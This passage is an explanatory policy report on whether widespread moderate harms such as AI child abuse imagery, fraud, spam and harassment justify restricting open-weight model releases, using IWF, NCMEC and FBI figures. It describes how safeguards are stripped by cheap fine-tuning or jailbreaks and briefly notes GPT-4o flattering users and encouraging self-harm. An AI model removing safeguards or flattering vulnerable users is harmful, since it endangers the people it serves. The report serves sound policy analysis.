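# Do widespread moderate harms justify restricting open-weight AI models, or only catastrophic risks?

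## What does it mean to restrict the release of model weights?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, such as Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1 or the image generator Stable Diffusion. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, runs only on servers that its developer controls or authorises. Developers, governments and researchers have argued for years over when a developer should withhold a model's parameters. Much of the argument concerns the risk that a published model could help someone cause a catastrophe, for example by making a biological weapon or breaking into systems that a whole country depends on. But people also use AI for fraud, spam, harassment and sexual images of children. No single incident of this kind is a catastrophe, but there are a great many of them, and whether together they can justify restricting a release is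 a separate dispute.

### What a developer publishes

The parameters, or weights, are numbers. A language model turns a prompt into a reply through a very long chain of arithmetic, and the weights determine what that arithmetic yields. Nobody chooses them by hand. The developer runs a training procedure that feeds the model example after example and adjusts the numbers slightly as it goes. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Yet the product is a set of files, and whoever holds a copy can run the model without paying for the training again. (People often call such models "open source", but most developers who publish weights keep the training data and training code to themselves.)

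With a closed model, the user sends a request to the developer's servers, which run the model. The request may come through a chat application or an API, an interface that lets other software send requests automatically. The developer can log the exchange, filter it, close an abuser's account or replace the model with a better one. With an open-weight model, the computing happens on the user's own machine, or on one rented from a cloud company, and the developer sees nothing. A hospital can then use a model without sending patient records to another firm. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024), a review that the US telecommunications agency NTIA wrote for the president, lists this kind of privacy among the main benefits of open weights. It also means the developer can't see when someone uses the model for fraud.

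A user who has the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a small dataset, and it costs a tiny fraction of the original training. Developers without much money use it to adapt models to minority languages, legal drafting or medical notes. It is also the usual way to remove a model's safeguards.

### Why safeguards come off and copies stay out

Developers protect a closed model mainly by filtering requests and replies and by training the model to refuse harmful requests. The filters are separate software, so a person running a downloaded model can leave them out. The refusals are trained into the weights, but further training can remove them. Researchers cited in *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update to an earlier edition of the Bengio report, reversed protective techniques by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. According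 to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), an attacker doesn't even need to collect the examples, because the protected model will write them if prompted in the right way.

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive hostile fine-tuning. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, reviewed these attempts and found that even the best safeguards lasted only several hundred fine-tuning steps when outside testers attacked them. Even a model that resists thousands of steps may fall to an attack that takes minutes and costs tens of dollars. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better, since nobody can reactivate what a model never learned. But it seems to work best for whole technical fields, such as the biology behind dangerous pathogens. Casper and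 colleagues found it much less durable against simple tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests. This makes it less useful against everyday harms such as scam emails, which require no rare knowledge and so leave developers with no obvious material to exclude.

Most people could not fine-tune a model, but one skilled person can strip its safeguards and upload the result for everyone else. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that someone has altered in this way. Users also get around closed models' refusals with cleverly worded prompts, known as jailbreaks, and some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, which customers have used to weaken safeguards. But the company running a closed model can respond when it notices.

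In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released later that year. Casper and colleagues report that this model is downloaded more than 3 million times a month. A model host (a site that distributes models, such as Hugging Face) can delete its copy, which stops many casual users but does not remove copies on private disks or file-sharing networks. The French company Mistral once released a model through BitTorrent, a network that NTIA describes as designed to be outside any one party's control.

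NTIA notes that people tend to run large or heavily used models in commercial data centres, where legal demands for removal have some effect. Such demands don't work for a small image generator on a home computer.

Wrongly withholding model weights is easier to correct than wrongly releasing them. A developer can publish withheld weights later, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on advanced open-weight models, notes that there is "no undo button" after release. This is a reason to examine a model carefully before releasing it, but it doesn't settle what would justify withholding it. Delay also harms people who would have used the model well.

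### From full release to a legal ban

Restrictions on the release of model weights range from licence conditions to a legal ban. Without any restriction, a developer publishes the weights for anyone to use as they like. It can instead publish them under a licence that forbids certain uses or limits redistribution, though NTIA observes that such licences can be hard to enforce. Vetted access is stricter, because only approved researchers or security firms get the model. In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step, with smaller versions before larger ones or a hosted service before the weights, and watches for problems between steps. The developer can also withhold the weights permanently and offer the model only through its own servers. A developer can choose any of these options on its own, but the strictest restriction is a government ban on publication.

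The Chinese company Z.ai used several of these steps with its model GLM-5.3. In August 2026 it announced that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would delay publishing the weights by two weeks (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Z.ai wrote in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that this ability had "developed faster than we expected". Vetted security partners tested the model first, then wider access followed, and Z.ai released the weights after the safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues, who work at Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, later built a similar general scheme, with a green zone for full release, a yellow zone for staged or restricted release and a red zone in which the developer suspends release.

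A staged release can also fail if the weights leak. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) recounts that Stability AI first offered Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, and someone leaked the weights 12 days later. She adds that serious research on a system's social effects generally takes weeks, months or sometimes years, so 12 days left little time for it.

NTIA concluded in July 2024 that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights but did not rule out future restrictions, and it advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act. Draft bills in Congress have since gone further. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a September 2026 draft that would let the federal government block models it finds unsafe. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission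 to Train AI Models*, describes a bill under which a new department would license work on "advanced" AI. Although Anthropic sells closed models, it joined the chipmaker Nvidia in opposing blanket bans on open weights, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether a government could implement a ban at all. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints.

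### Two kinds of harm and two positions

Diffuse harm consists of many separate incidents, each limited in scale. AI-generated sexual images of children are an example. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making them. Each image may gravely wrong a particular child, but the case for a general restriction would rest on the number of images.

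A catastrophic threshold is a level of deaths or damage, usually from one event, above which a risk justifies special measures under a rule. Some statutes set the level in lives or money. Tse and colleagues use "red lines", which are unacceptable outcomes in areas such as biological threats and cyberattacks, and they place a model that crosses one in the red zone. Their scheme covers only general-purpose models near the frontier of capability, so it excludes an image generator that runs on a home computer, even if people use it to make large amounts of abuse imagery.

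Those who would restrict weights because of diffuse harm argue that the victims of a hundred thousand frauds lose as much as if one disaster had ruined them all, so the law should not address only the disaster. Police and courts act after the fact against offenders who are numerous, often anonymous and often abroad, whereas a release is one decision by one identifiable company, made before anyone has suffered. Releasing the weights also removes the monitoring that might have caught the abuse. Supporters can also cite Bengio and colleagues' point that small increases in risk, each tolerable alone, can add up to a large one over successive releases. Delaying a release or giving vetted users access first might be enough, without a ban.

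Those who would restrict weights only for catastrophic risk argue that withholding a model takes it from every student, small company and hospital that would have used it lawfully, in order to hinder a minority who may turn to a closed model or an older tool. In their view, the law can punish people who commit fraud or harassment, and society has time to learn and adapt to scams and spam. After a catastrophe, they argue, punishment repairs nothing and society gets no second attempt. Several companies took this position, or something near it, in comments to NTIA in 2024. The software firm Databricks argued that the benefits of open models substantially outweigh the marginal risks, even at the frontier. GitHub, which hosts software and models, wrote that the available evidence did not support government restrictions.

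### The GPT-2 release of 2019

The first famous case of withholding a language model was a response to moderate harms, though the view that only catastrophic risks justify restriction is now common. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. It could write coherent paragraphs on many subjects, though it took a few tries to get a good one. OpenAI published a much smaller version and withheld the full weights, the training code and the dataset. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the uses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing. The list doesn't include weapons or mass casualties. OpenAI feared that fluent text would become easy to produce and that people would use it to deceive and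 abuse one another at scale.

OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but it hoped to gain time. It released the model in four sizes over nine months: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Meanwhile, it shared the larger versions with outside partners under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI cited the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy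 and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI judged too low for the detector to be used on its own.

OpenAI's staff also monitored public forums where people organise disinformation and abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) reports that they found discussion of misuse, including spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone was writing the code for it. Most of the people discussing misuse showed little technical understanding, and their interest had faded by the May release. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

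That could mean the delay worked or that it was never needed, and the evidence fits both explanations. Solaiman and colleagues noted that it was still hard to get convincing messages out of GPT-2 consistently without a person checking them, so spammers may have had little use for it. They also warned that governments and skilled criminals don't plan on public forums. OpenAI was also not the only possible source, since by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. One student in Munich decided against publishing a copy after talking with other researchers, while a group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. We can learn little from GPT-2 about the far stronger text models of 2026, and almost nothing about models that generate images or voices.

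People at the time also disagreed about the episode. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, wrote that the release strategy could have been much better, whether or not withholding was right. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but doubted that "all the fanfare was warranted". Yet his own institute had adopted a staged release for Grover, a similar model that writes news articles. In 2019, serious developers were prepared to limit the release of a model because of spam, impersonation and fake news.

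The two sides still disagree on questions that OpenAI could not answer then. They disagree about how much harm fraud, abuse imagery, spam and harassment do, how much of it involves open-weight models, and how much of it a restriction would prevent, given what people can already do with closed models and older tools. They also disagree about whether something else, such as laws against the acts themselves or duties on the sites and apps that carry them, could prevent that harm with fewer drawbacks.

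## How much everyday harm involves open-weight models?

Counts of AI-related harm usually begin with a victim's complaint, a company's report or a picture an analyst found online. These records seldom show which model was used, because fraud victims and analysts see only the message or picture it produced.

Companies that run closed models can report the abuse they notice, but no such record exists when someone abuses an open-weight model on their own computer. The visible evidence is the altered models people share on model hosts and how often others download them. Researchers therefore mostly count incidents for closed models and tools for open-weight ones, and comparing the two counts doesn't show each type's share of the abuse. Model hosts provide plenty of evidence about abuse imagery, but the official US figures on fraud, spam and harassment contain nothing comparable.

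### Abuse imagery of children

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British non-profit, searches for child abuse imagery online and works to get it removed. The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) reports 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos for 2025, 14% more than in 2024. All of that growth was in video. Analysts found 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, which implies that the number of still images fell by roughly a third. But in October 2026 the IWF announced that it had found more still images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the numbers as 6,310 and 4,512, respectively.

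AI-generated material still makes up a small share of confirmed reports of child abuse material. The IWF's *Annual Report 2025* lists 311,610 confirmed reports. Only 491 reports that year, or about one in 630, contained realistic AI-generated material, up from 193 in 2024, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The AI share of videos is larger. The IWF's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025* gives 63,682 criminal videos, and the AI-generated ones amount to about 5% of that number. The growth rate depends heavily on what is counted. Between 2024 and 2025, AI-generated material grew by 14% measured in images and videos together, by 154% measured in reports, and more than 260-fold measured in videos alone.

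All of these figures depend on what analysts find. They exclude images that offenders keep on private disks, and a single offender who posts a large set can raise them considerably. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* warns that creators sometimes generate many images of the same child, so the number of images doesn't show how many children are depicted.

Many of the children in these images are real. An offender can fine-tune an image generator on as few as 20 pictures of a particular child in about 15 minutes, according to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). Offenders also use photographs of past abuse in this way, which victimises the survivor again. In the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) identified more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated abuse imagery in 2024 and 2025. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* adds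 that in many of those cases the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to the child. The true number of victims is surely higher, since this figure includes only children who were identified.

IWF analysts put 65% of the AI-generated videos from 2025 in the most severe category under UK law, which includes rape and sexual torture. They put 43% of other criminal videos in that category.

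### What inflated the US figures

NCMEC runs the CyberTipline, through which companies and the public report suspected sexual exploitation of children in the United States. Its numbers are far larger than the British ones. It received 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The 22-fold rise in reports from 2024 to 2025 doesn't necessarily mean that the problem itself grew that much.

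One division of Amazon filed 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after scans of material Amazon had gathered to train AI models. Before using the material, the company compared the files with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. A match suggests that the material included an existing photograph of a real child. It doesn't mean that anyone used AI to make an image. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) reports that Amazon removed the files before training but did not tell child safety officials where they came from, which made it harder to find the offenders.

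The confusion arose because the CyberTipline's form has a single box labelled "Generative AI", which companies tick for very different reasons, as Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains. A tick may mean that a user generated an abuse image, typed a request for one, or uploaded an old image to an AI tool, or that the company found an old image in its training data. Amazon has since said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. It had also set its matching threshold low to avoid missing anything and expected a high share of false positives, so many of the files it reported may not have been abuse imagery.

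This took months to come out. In September 2025, NCMEC wrote in *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call* (2025) that AI-related reports had "soared" from 6,835 in the first half of 2024 to 440,419 in the first half of 2025. The New York Times had already published a slightly higher figure, 485,000, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet, and the press release for a Senate bill on AI and child safety cited the article. Pfefferkorn calculates that at least 78% of those 485,000 reports involved no AI-generated abuse imagery. The earlier figures may have the same problem. The same Amazon division filed 30,759 reports in 2024, and if it ticked the box on all of them, they would make up almost half of that year's 67,000 AI-related reports.

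Without Amazon, about 400,000 reports remain for 2025, out of 21.3 million CyberTipline reports on all subjects. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) sorts most of them by what happened:

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Users altering or manipulating an abuse file with an AI tool, without a text prompt | over 145,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little information to say what it was | over 133,000 |
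| Users trying to generate abuse imagery from an uploaded file and a text prompt | over 30,000 |
| Abuse imagery in training data, from companies other than Amazon's AI division | over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse imagery | over 7,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as grooming through chat | about 3,000 |

When most people hear of 1.5 million reports, they probably imagine reports like the 7,000 near the bottom. But some of the 145,000 and the 133,000 may also involve new imagery.

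Companies also miss AI-generated material. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos in CyberTipline reports as AI-generated, while the companies that sent the reports had flagged only about 11,000. The companies' labels therefore understate the harm, although the number of reports exaggerates it. The 158,000 files are probably the best single US measure, but they cover three years and NCMEC doesn't say how many children they show.

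CyberTipline reports are a poor measure of how much abuse involves open-weight models. OpenAI filed about 75,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025, second only to Amazon, but a large number of reports from a closed service may reflect careful monitoring more than heavy abuse. Images that someone makes at home with Stable Diffusion reach the CyberTipline only if that person later uploads them to a service that detects them.

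### Image generators that imitate real people

Data from model hosts is much more direct evidence. For *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) collected data on every model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a host popular with people who make AI images. Uploaders use the tag for models that produce pictures of a particular real person. By December 2024 there were 34,439 of these models, and users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022.

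Four in five of the models were LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), which are small add-on files. A user can train a LoRA on a consumer computer with pictures of one person, then run it together with the original model, whose weights stay unchanged. Both this method and ordinary fine-tuning require a base model whose weights are available, so none of the 34,439 models would run without some open-weight image generator.

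Hawkins and colleagues examined and hand-labelled about 15,000 versions of two open-weight image generators, Stable Diffusion and Flux. They found 2,083 designed to depict identifiable people, and 96% of these depicted women. Versions of this kind made up 7% of those based on Stable Diffusion and 29% of those based on Flux, which had been out for only a few months. Most of the best-known targets were actresses and musicians, but one woman with the "Celebrity" tag had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

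Far fewer people make these models than download them. About 2,800 accounts had uploaded "Celebrity" models to Civitai, and one had uploaded 975 of them. These figures predate Civitai's ban on models of real people.

It is unclear how many of these models people used to make sexual images. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of them "sexy", but only 77 models "nude" and 46 "nsfw" (not safe for work). Civitai already prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to be discreet, and some clearly were. But a model of a real person can also make non-sexual images. Hawkins and colleagues did not run any of the models, for ethical reasons, and could not see what downloaders made. A single download may have led to no images or to thousands. The 14.9 million downloads therefore show a large supply of tools and a large demand for them, but not how many abusive images people made or how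 many victims there were.

### Video generators

The best evidence on video comes from *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025, revised 2026), in which Kamachee, Casper and colleagues studied which open-weight video generators people use for explicit material. They first searched Hugging Face for general-purpose video models from 2024 or later with more than 10,000 downloads in the previous month, and grouped the results into ten families. They then checked more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups to see whether a visitor could count search results. Few allowed this, so they settled on six Reddit forums, three of them for explicit material, plus Civitai and a site that archives Civitai's models to evade moderation.

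The researchers searched each source for the name of every model family and compared the family's share of the explicit results with its share of the ordinary ones. Two families accounted for most of the explicit hits on Reddit. Stable Video Diffusion, from the British company Stability AI, had 45.5% of them, compared with 24.0% of the hits on ordinary forums. Wan 2.x, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had 40.1%, compared with 15.8%. On Civitai and the archive, Wan made up 62.0% of the explicit models and 41.2% of the ordinary ones.

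Kamachee and colleagues also counted videos on Civitai. Wan accounted for 94.1% of the explicit videos and 90.6% of the others, so its high share of explicit videos mostly reflects its general popularity on the site.

The shares on Reddit and among Civitai's models are better evidence, because Wan is clearly more popular there for explicit material than for other purposes. But the ten families are all open-weight, so the percentages show only how open-weight use divides among them. They don't show that Wan produces 40% or 62% of explicit AI video, or that open-weight models produce most of it. Kamachee and colleagues also ran the Reddit search for only one closed model, xAI's Grok Imagine, which they chose because it is unusually permissive and its owner allows explicit video. Grok accounted for 12.7% of the explicit discussions, which is the closest their data come to a comparison between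 open and closed models.

The searches also count any post or model that contains a name, so a question about how to install Wan counts as much as a video that someone made with it. And explicit material isn't necessarily abusive. Kamachee and colleagues used it as a stand-in for abuse imagery because searching for abuse imagery itself raises ethical and legal problems, and they assumed that a model popular for one is popular for the other. This is plausible, since a model that can depict a consenting adult naked needs little more to depict someone who never agreed, but how much of the explicit material is abusive remains unknown.

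Kamachee and colleagues also searched Civitai and Hugging Face in May 2026 for models with suggestive words in their names, such as "undress" and "petite", and found more than 29,000. They caution that one such word doesn't prove that a model is meant to produce abuse imagery.

### Apps built on other people's models

Many people make abuse imagery through websites, without downloading a model. Some use sites that "undress" a photograph, and others use companion sites where they chat with a simulated character. In September 2023, 34 providers of fake intimate images had over 24 million unique visitors, according to figures from the research company Graphika cited by Kamachee and colleagues. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* describes companion sites in 2025 that offered explicit conversations with simulated children and could also generate criminal images. Members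 of the public had reached these sites by clicking advertisements on mainstream social media.

The operator of such a site may be running an open-weight model, even though the site looks like a closed service to the user. Kamachee and colleagues describe a supply chain in which a developer publishes the weights, a model host distributes them, hobbyists adapt them for explicit material, and an app's operator offers the adapted version through a simple web page. So an incident on a website can also depend on open weights, though an outsider usually can't tell which model the operator runs.

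The IWF also notes that many abuse images come from people with powerful hardware, who use complicated procedures that can take months to learn. That description fits users who run and modify models on their own machines. It is consistent with Casper and colleagues' finding that altered open-weight image models are the most common tools for making abuse imagery of children. Open-weight models are strongly linked to both abuse images and videos, though none of these studies can give the percentage made with them. The link is most certain for models that imitate a particular person.

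### Fraud

There is a good deal of data on the money lost to fraud but very little on the models used. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of about $20.9 billion, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Of these, 22,364 complaints (2.2%) mentioned AI, with reported losses of $893 million (4.3% of the total). No earlier edition had detailed AI-related losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), so there is no trend yet.

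The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if it contains any reference to AI, which can exaggerate AI's role. A man who loses his savings to a fake investment platform that promised profits from an "AI trading robot" will probably mention AI, even if the scammers never used any. The definition also misses victims who never suspected AI, such as a woman who spends months in an online romance with a language model and always believes she is writing to a person. Actual AI-related losses could therefore be higher or lower than $893 million.

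The FBI thinks the reported losses from AI-linked scams are too low. Investment scams with a reported link to AI cost victims $632 million, while all investment scams cost over $8 billion, and the FBI treats the difference as a sign that many victims don't realise how much AI is involved. This inference is weak, because the same difference would appear if most investment scammers did not use AI. Investment scams involving cryptocurrency, which cost victims $7.2 billion, are largely the work of criminal gangs in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to run them. Those gangs may well use language models to write messages, but we can't infer that from the difference between the two totals.

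The role of AI also varies with the type of crime. The FBI's figures for 2025 allow a comparison:

| Type of complaint | All complaints | Complaints mentioning AI | Share | Losses where AI was mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0 million |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3 million |
| Romance fraud | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0 million |
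| Extortion | 89,129 | 1,764 | 2.0% | $2.9 million |
| Harassment and stalking | 21,557 | 763 | 3.5% | $1.4 million |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% | $10.3 million |

In business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive or supplier and asks an employee to send money. The FBI assigns every complaint to one type of crime, but the types in its AI breakdown add up to 13,496 complaints, about 8,900 fewer than its total, so the shares may be too low.

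Investment fraud makes up 71% of the AI-related losses. These scammers use text models to hold thousands of differently worded conversations at once, and video and voice models to fake endorsements by celebrities and company heads. Voice cloning on its own appears mainly in "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to these scams in 2025. That is a small sum given how much attention voice cloning gets, but it may be an undercount, because victims who never doubted the voice might not mention AI.

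The FBI doesn't say which models the scammers used, so none of the $893 million can be assigned to open-weight or closed models. The link to open-weight models may be weaker for scams than for abuse imagery, because closed models are less likely to refuse the request. Most will refuse to make a sexual image of a classmate, but they will often write a friendly message to a stranger or a polite email about an invoice, since the text looks innocent. Scammers might still prefer open-weight models to avoid leaving records with a company, or because they are cheaper at a large scale, but these are guesses that can't be tested with the FBI's data. Scammers can also clone voices with either commercial services or open-weight models.

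Fraud does serious harm to its victims. The average loss in a complaint that mentioned AI was about $40,000, compared with $20,699 across all complaints. People over 60 filed 3,143 of the AI-related complaints and lost $352 million, or about $112,000 each. A few very large losses push these averages up, so the typical victim lost less. But a retired person may be unable to earn back even half of $112,000.

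### Spam and harassment

Spam was one of OpenAI's main worries when it withheld GPT-2, and it is the hardest of the four harms to measure through its victims, because most people delete a spam message without telling anyone. The nearest category in the FBI's data is phishing and spoofing, in which someone poses as a legitimate company to obtain money or passwords. It is the most common type of complaint, with 191,561 in 2025, but only 803 of those mentioned AI. We can't infer much from that low share about how many phishing messages a language model wrote, because an email gives its reader no reason to mention AI, whether it is fluent or clumsy. The category also excludes ordinary advertising spam.

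These complaints don't identify models either. If spam harms people mainly by leading them into fraud, counting it as a separate harm risks counting the same loss twice. The remaining harm is the time people and companies spend filtering and deleting messages, which the FBI doesn't measure.

In the FBI's data, 763 of 21,557 complaints of harassment or stalking mentioned AI. That is 3.5%, a higher share than for romance fraud. But people who are being bullied rarely complain to an internet crime centre, and the recorded losses of $1.4 million measure almost none of the harm, which is mostly fear and humiliation.

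Surveys of young people suggest that fake sexual images have become a familiar part of harassment. Hawkins and colleagues cite one in which 15% of US high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone associated with their school, and another in which 13% of UK teenagers had experienced a sexually explicit deepfake. The first figure can't show how many students were victims, because if 300 students hear about one victim, all 300 count toward it. The second might include teenagers who only saw such an image, since "experienced" is vague.

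The IWF and the helpline Childline run Report Remove, a British service that lets under-18s report nude or sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports of images that the children believed were fake, already more than the 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) notes that some of these images may have been made with ordinary image editing. Many children will also not know about the service or will be too ashamed to use it.

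Offenders also use fake images for blackmail. NCMEC has seen cases in which an offender generated a nude picture of a child after the child refused to send one, then threatened to publish it. The FBI received more than 75,000 submissions about sexual blackmail in 2025, over 11,000 of them from people under 20. The FBI doesn't say how many involved fake images, but only 1,764 extortion complaints of any kind mentioned AI. Most sexual blackmail still seems to involve real pictures or no pictures at all.

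Harassment with fake sexual images is linked to open weights in the same way as other abuse imagery, because the same tools produce it. But anyone can write insults, threats and false rumours without AI, and neither the FBI's count nor the school surveys measure how often harassers use a text model, let alone an open-weight one.

### How the four harms compare

The four harms rank differently depending on whether one looks at severity, numbers or the link to open weights.

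| Harm | Severity for each victim | Best recent measures | Link to open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse imagery | Very high, and often lasting, because images keep circulating | 8,029 items that the IWF found in 2025; over 275 child victims that NCMEC identified in 2024–25; no comparable count of adult victims | Strong for images and video, and complete for add-ons that imitate one person |
| Fraud | High: about $40,000 on average in complaints that mention AI | 22,364 US complaints and $893 million in 2025 | Not recorded |
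| Spam | Slight, unless it leads to fraud | 803 US phishing complaints that mention AI in 2025 | Not recorded |
| Harassment | From irritation to lasting fear | 763 US complaints that mention AI in 2025; 420 UK children reporting suspected fakes in half a year | Strong for sexual images, not recorded for text |

Fraud has the largest measured losses, but the FBI's figures don't show whether open-weight models account for nearly all of them or hardly any. Abuse imagery has far fewer identified victims, but there is much better evidence that open-weight models are involved. Adding all four harms together and attributing the total to open-weight models would use evidence about image generators to support a claim about fraud.

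The evidence of everyday harm concerns open-weight image and video generators, some of them small enough to run on a home computer. It is much weaker for large text models such as Llama and DeepSeek's R1, which much of the political argument is about. This difference matters for deciding which models to restrict. Anyone who wants to withhold a text model because of fraud would first need to find out how many scammers use open-weight text models, for instance by examining computers that police seize from scam operations.

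## Would withholding the weights have prevented the harm?

Suppose police seized a hundred computers from scam operations and found the same open-weight text model on all of them. This would show the scammers used the model, but not that they would have stopped scamming without it. Someone who can't get a model may turn to an older open-weight one, talk a closed one into helping, go back to Photoshop or a handwritten script, or give up. Withholding weights prevents harm only when people give up, or when the substitute is slower, worse or easier to detect.

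Researchers try to estimate marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what closed models and older tools already make possible. A harmful model can have a low marginal risk if people can already do the same harm in other ways.

### Six steps for estimating what a release adds

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for estimating marginal risk, adapted from threat modelling in computer security. One of its worked examples is fake intimate images of adults.

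First, the analyst names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here, the threat comes mostly from individuals, or groups on sites such as Reddit and Telegram, who make sexual images of people they know or of public figures. Second, the analyst describes the risk that exists without open-weight models. People made such images with Photoshop long before image generators existed, and by 2020 users of a Telegram bot had made over 100,000 sexualised images of women with cruder machine-learning methods. Third, the analyst lists the existing defences. Social media companies can remove the images, and the non-profit Stop NCII coordinates removals across platforms, but the older software runs on ordinary computers and has spread widely.

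The fourth step is to look for evidence that open-weight models make things worse, and Kapoor and colleagues found plenty. Someone can fine-tune an open-weight image generator on one person's pictures and share the result with people who lack the skill to make such images in Photoshop. The developer of a closed model can block such requests, but users of an open-weight model can easily get around its guardrails. The fifth step is to ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. Many image generators run on a laptop or a phone, so Kapoor and colleagues judged that preventing people from getting them is "generally not feasible". They thought it more realistic to target the versions that people tailor for abuse and the images themselves. The last step is to state the uncertainties. Even if future models had robust safeguards, people would keep misusing the old ones, and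 enforcement might drive those people to encrypted or anonymous platforms.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open-weight models add considerable risk of fake intimate images, but they saw little prospect of reducing that risk by controlling the models, since most had already been released. Withholding the next model can therefore prevent very little harm even when releasing such models does a lot.

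They also applied the six steps to seven published studies, each on a different kind of misuse. They graded how complete each study's argument was, so a low grade doesn't mean the harm is small. Only a 2023 report by Thiel and colleagues, on AI-generated sexual images of children, covered all six steps. A 2023 paper by Hazell on spear phishing (scam emails tailored to their recipient) was much less complete.

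| Step | Thiel and colleagues on abuse imagery of children | Hazell on spear phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Clear: hobbyist groups and forums that share the images | Clear: low-skilled criminals who leave the writing to a language model |
| Existing risk | Clear: under 1% of the material on abuse forums was computer-generated and photorealistic | Partial: examples of successful scams, but no estimate of the overall harm |
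| Existing defences | Clear: criminal law, and software that recognises known images | Missing: little on how well email services already block such messages |
| Evidence of added risk | Clear: most of the computer-generated material came from Stable Diffusion | Missing: nothing on how open-weight models would get past those defences |
| Ease of defence | Clear: several options, with the weaknesses of each | Partial: some AI-based defences, but nothing on whether existing ones would hold |
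| Uncertainty | Clear: better models to come, unsettled law | Missing |

Hazell's paper does not show whether a scammer with an open-weight model steals more than a scammer without one. There are reasons to expect that withholding a text model would make little difference. A mail filter can catch a phishing email whether a person or a model wrote it, and a scammer who loses one text model has many others to choose from, including closed ones. These reasons don't rest on measurements, which remain rare. In November 2026 Tse and colleagues wrote that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what is already available.

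The Kapoor paper has 25 authors, including employees of Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, which publish or host open models. Those employees have an interest in low estimates, though the paper's estimate for intimate images was high. The paper also warns that its six steps can't settle whether to release a model, because they leave out the benefits of release and any risk nobody has thought of yet.

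### Why NTIA found added risk and still advised against restrictions

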